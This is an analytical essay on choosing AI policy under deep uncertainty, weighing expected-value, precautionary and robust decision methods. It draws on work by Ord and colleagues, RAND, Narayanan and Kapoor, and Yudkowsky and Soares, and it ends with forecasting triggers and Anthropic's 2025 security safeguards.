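Arguing from a tiny chance of an enormous loss can support opposite policies on AI. One person can claim a tiny chance that restricting research will prevent human extinction, while another claims a tiny chance that the restrictions will cause it by delaying a machine that would have stopped a pandemic. If the stakes are enormous on both sides, the choice depends on which probability is larger, and neither can be known.

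A tiny probability can still be a good reason to act. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) reports that experts put the annual chance of a large asteroid impact at about one in a billion, and that governments still spend large sums on assessing the danger. Astronomers can support that figure with craters and telescope surveys, while the mugger offers no evidence.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the bigger the possible disaster, the lower the probability at which people should take a warning seriously. It answers the mugging objection by noting that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That seems right as a reply to people who dismiss every warning about AI as a mugging. Even the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who thought extinction from AI unlikely, gave it a 0.38% chance. But the mugger could also claim a 10% chance of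 paying up, so the source of a probability matters as well as its size.

The paper compares AI researchers with the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either, and the paper argues that people have to work with rough expert judgements whenever doing nothing is one of the options. The comparison supports listening to warnings, but it makes the evidence about AI look stronger than it is, because the *Challenger* engineers had examined damaged seals from earlier flights, while AI researchers have no earlier superintelligence to examine.

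### If the argument itself is wrong

An expert who calculates a probability has normally assumed that her own argument is sound. Ord and colleagues show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A).

P(X|A) is the figure in the expert's report, P(¬A) is the chance that her argument has a serious flaw, and P(X|¬A) is the chance of catastrophe if it does. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The first term, P(X|A)P(A), is then about one in a billion, and the second, P(X|¬A)P(¬A), is one in a million. The reader's probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure,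 and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

Ord and colleagues were writing about particle accelerators, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. Physicists had calculated extremely low risks, so almost any allowance for error would raise them. For a very high estimate, the same formula has the opposite effect. Suppose a pessimist's argument implies a 95% chance of catastrophe. A reader who gives the argument an even chance of being sound, and puts catastrophe at 10% if it is not, gets

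0.95 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 ≈ 53%.

Doubt about an argument moves the estimate towards what the reader would believe without it. When the argument is nearly certain to be sound, a moderate estimate hardly changes, as in Ord and colleagues' example of a move from 10% to 10.001%. Arguments about AI are much less reliable than that, so the correction can be large even for a moderate estimate.

Ord and colleagues judge how reliable an argument is by dividing it into a theory, which supplies general principles, a model, which applies them to the case, and a calculation, which works out the result. A forecaster might, for example, have a theory that AI will take over research once it can do long enough tasks, and a model in which the length of those tasks doubles every four months. If the theory has an 80% chance of being adequate, the model has a 70% chance given the theory, and the arithmetic has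 a 98% chance of being right, then the chance that all three are sound is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.98, or about 55%. Checking the arithmetic again could raise that only to 56%. Arithmetic does fail, though, and they cite a study of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results were flawed, mostly through rounding and copying errors.

A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If each has a 30% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 9%. But two forecasts that rely on METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic would both fail if that estimate were wrong.

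The formula can also change the decision about the precaution that costs 1. Suppose a sceptic's model gives early arrival a 2% chance, and she is 80% confident in the model. If she would put early arrival at 20% without it, her overall figure is

0.02 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 5.6%,

and she should buy the precaution. If she would instead fall back on 12%, roughly what Laplace's rule gives for AGI in the next ten years, she gets 4% and should refuse. So even a confident sceptic needs to say what she would believe if her model were wrong, and she may find this harder than building the model.

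### Planning without a best guess

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed a method for decisions in which people can't agree on the probabilities. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, call it robust decision making. Instead of predicting the future and then choosing the best plan for it, planners start with a plan and search for futures in which it fails. They work in four steps:

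1. The people involved list their goals, the actions available to them and the things they are uncertain about.
2. A computer calculates how each plan would turn out under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions.
3. Analysts look for what the failures have in common.
4. The planners change the plan to deal with those failures, or decide to accept them, and run the test again.

They stop when they have a plan that does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, in a wide range of futures, even though it may not be the best plan in any of them. Such plans are usually adaptive, meaning they list trends to watch and the actions to take if those trends change.

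A water agency in Southern California used the method to revise a plan that ignored climate change. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) reports that RAND tested the plan in 200 possible futures and counted it as a failure when its cost, including the cost of water shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of them. High costs occurred only when all three of these conditions were present: rainfall fell by at least 10%, less of the rain soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected.

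RAND then tested an adaptive version with the same early investments. Every five years the agency would compare its projected supply with demand and act if the gap exceeded a preset threshold. This reduced the failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose a version with more recycling and more storage for dry years, which had 25 failures. The agency won support from customers who doubted climate change, because they could see that the new plan was safer without accepting a climate forecast.

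The method can also show when a conclusion depends on a single assumption. In 2007 Congress was considering whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND tested thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors and found that almost any other assumption about those payments reversed the conclusion.

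### Three rules for the same choice

Suppose a government can carry on as it is, prepare for powerful AI and review its plans regularly, or halt research. Here are some invented losses for each choice in three futures:

| Choice | Early and dangerous | Early and mild | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Prepare and review | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Halt research | 4 | 6 | 4 |

An official who minimises expected loss needs a probability for each future. If she gives the early and dangerous future a probability of 2%, she should carry on. At 10% she should prepare, and at 70% she should halt research. Preparing is the best choice between about 7% and 50%, however she divides the remaining probability between the other two futures.

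A strictly precautionary official looks only at the worst outcome of each choice. The worst losses are 20, 7 and 6, so she halts research. She would do so even if the dangerous future had a one in a million chance, because her rule ignores probabilities. Milder versions of precaution, such as asking developers to show that a system is safe before they release it, still require somebody to decide how much doubt to accept.

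An official who wants a robust choice compares each loss with the smallest loss available in that future. Carrying on falls short of the best choice by 16 in the dangerous future and is the best choice in the other two. Preparing falls short by 3 in the dangerous future and by 1 in each of the others. Halting is best in the dangerous future but falls short by 6 and 4 in the others. If she can tolerate a shortfall of 3, preparing is acceptable in all three futures, carrying on in two and halting in one. She therefore prepares, and she can halt research at a later review if the dangerous future starts to look likely.

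### The choice of futures

The robust official states no probabilities, but her result depends on which futures are in the table. If an analyst split "late" into ten futures, one for each decade in which AI might arrive, carrying on would be acceptable in 11 of 12 futures instead of 2 of 3, even though nothing about AI had changed. Anyone impressed by the larger fraction is treating the 12 futures as equally likely. Leaving a future out of the table amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

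In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) take seriously the objection that a measure of robustness may amount to a probability measure, which planners under deep uncertainty are supposed to lack, though they suggest that there may be an answer. They also note that robust decision making is mainly a procedure for setting out a choice. Some of its inventors say that it doesn't determine the best strategy and only reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs that people can think about.

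The method is less vulnerable to the objection when used in that way. The water agency learned which three conditions would together make its plan fail, which was useful whether or not the fraction of failures, 120 out of 200, meant anything. Lempert and colleagues also allow probabilities late in the analysis, once planners know which few uncertainties matter. They then ask how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. Answering this break-even question is easier than giving an exact probability.

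Enormous stakes remain a problem for robust decision making. Lempert and colleagues tell analysts to include doubtful futures rather than risk leaving out an important one. But if somebody adds a future in which carrying on loses a million, it will dominate every comparison, just as the mugger's promise did. The statistician Leonard Savage had already noticed that a similar rule, minimising the largest possible shortfall, could be too sensitive to unlikely disasters. Lempert and colleagues would examine such a future closely and remove it if it proved implausible. That is sensible, but it requires a judgement about probability, so the method reduces the number of such judgements without eliminating them.

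The method also needs a model that connects actions to results. The water agency had a good one because engineers understand reservoirs and rainfall. Nobody has a comparable model of how a treaty or a safety test would affect superintelligence, so for now planners can use the method's questions more easily than its calculations.

### Resilience, a halt or planning scenarios

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base AI policy on probabilities of catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither usefully comparable past events nor a precise model. Often they can't say whether a policy would raise or lower the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor add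 that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

*AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Many of the policies it proposes would help however AI develops, including early-warning systems, compulsory accident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. It opposes most attempts to confine powerful AI to a few companies, because one flaw can affect everyone at once if they all rely on the same few models, and a single leak would defeat the whole policy. A follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, urges policymakers to react quickly to unforeseen effects instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction".

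Narayanan and Kapoor's case is persuasive for fraud, cyberattacks and lost jobs, which societies can survive and learn from. It is weaker for a catastrophe that nobody survives. They acknowledge that some of their proposals, such as promoting competition and releasing models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these proposals cautiously for now and be ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. To accept that risk now, a government has to think that superintelligence is unlikely or some way off, so it is still relying on a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that restrictions would fail anyway, because the knowledge needed to build capable models has already spread and the cost keeps falling.

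Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also distrust forecasts of dates, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They argue in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that people can know a technology is coming without knowing when. Leo Szilard could warn the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, but he couldn't have told it that the first would be ready to test in six years. Yudkowsky and Soares think there may be no clear warning before it is too late for governments to act, so people must act while uncertain or not at all. They want an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

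They are right that not knowing the date is different from knowing that it is far off. The forecasts they cite illustrate this, although less one-sidedly than they suggest. The Metaculus date for general AI fell from 2049 to 2033 between 2021 and 2023, but it has since moved in both directions. Their conclusion depends much more on the premise that smarter-than-human AI would be lethal than on timing. Someone who accepts everything they say about timing, but thinks such a machine would probably be harmless, has little reason to halt research. The government acted on Szilard's warning in stages. It first set up a committee and spent $6,000 on materials, and it began building bombs on a large scale only after further research had made them look feasible.

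Sarma and colleagues, in RAND's 2026 report, recommend something closer to that staged response. They would use AI forecasts to choose scenarios that are plausible and serious, and that governments are not ready for, just as military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They recommend starting now on preparations that are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor want many of the same things. For policies that make sense only if AGI comes early, Sarma and colleagues would state that assumption and set triggers for reconsidering it.

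Language models drafted most of the RAND report, so its factual claims deserve checking. It says the range of forecasts has narrowed, but in 2026 forecasters were still giving dates from 2027 to beyond 2050. It also says a change of wording can move a survey's date by ten to fifteen years, but the gap in the 2023 AI Impacts survey was 17 years. Neither mistake weakens the report's advice, which would be at least as good if forecasters disagreed more than the report says.

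### Setting a trigger

A trigger lets people postpone a cost until they have more evidence. How well this works depends on how often the warning arrives in time. Take the precaution that costs 1 and saves 20, and suppose early arrival has a 10% chance. Buying now gives an expected gain of 1. Suppose instead that a government waits for a warning sign that appears in time in 80% of the cases in which AI arrives early, and appears as a false alarm in 10% of the others. It then pays for the precaution 17% of the time (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) and saves 20 in 8% of cases, so its expected gain is

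20 × 0.08 − 0.17 = 1.43.

Waiting is better. But if the sign appears in time in only 30% of early arrivals, the gain from waiting falls to 0.48, and the government should buy now. With these numbers, waiting is worthwhile only if that share exceeds about 57%. Much of RAND's practical disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about how often the sign would appear in time, which nobody has measured yet.

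A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to build and has to be ready when AI can complete tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 hours. If this time horizon doubles every four months, it will double four and a half times in 18 months, or grow by a factor of about 23. Work on the safeguard must therefore start when the horizon is about seven hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already above seven hours in February 2026, so a government that needed this safeguard should have been building it by then.

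Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers: AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, they think planners should revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines. Like forecasts, both triggers need resolution criteria. A model's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon, so requiring success four times in five instead of half the time could delay the first trigger by about nine months if horizons keep growing at the current rate.

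The report recommends clear triggers for reassessment but warns against trip wires that automatically set off a fixed response. AI has passed professional exams and scored near the maximum on many difficult benchmarks, but none of these events on its own dramatically changed policy. People disagree about what such a result means when it happens, and those who set a trip wire can't foresee everything that will matter when it is reached. The warning is fair, but a promise to reassess can also become a way to avoid acting. The water agency went further by requiring corrective action when its threshold was exceeded.

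What to watch also depends on the danger. Sarma and colleagues think security measures should be based on what a model can do in tests, because a model that could help someone design a pathogen is dangerous before it goes on sale. Programmes for displaced workers can start after job losses and falling wages appear, but governments have to pass the laws and set up the programmes in advance, which can take years.

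AI companies already use security triggers. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than it had used for any earlier model. Its policy required those protections for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could not rule it out as it had for previous models. It therefore strengthened its defences against theft of the model and added filters to block dangerous requests about such weapons.

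This was a break-even decision as much as a scientific finding. The protections were a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent, so a serious possibility of that harm was enough to justify them. Waiting for proof could have meant waiting until an attack happened. But Anthropic had written the policy, overseen the testing and judged the results itself. The more a trigger would restrict a company, the more reason the company has to test less thoroughly, interpret unclear results in its own favor or rewrite the rule. Someone without a stake in the answer should run the tests for a trigger that would halt development.
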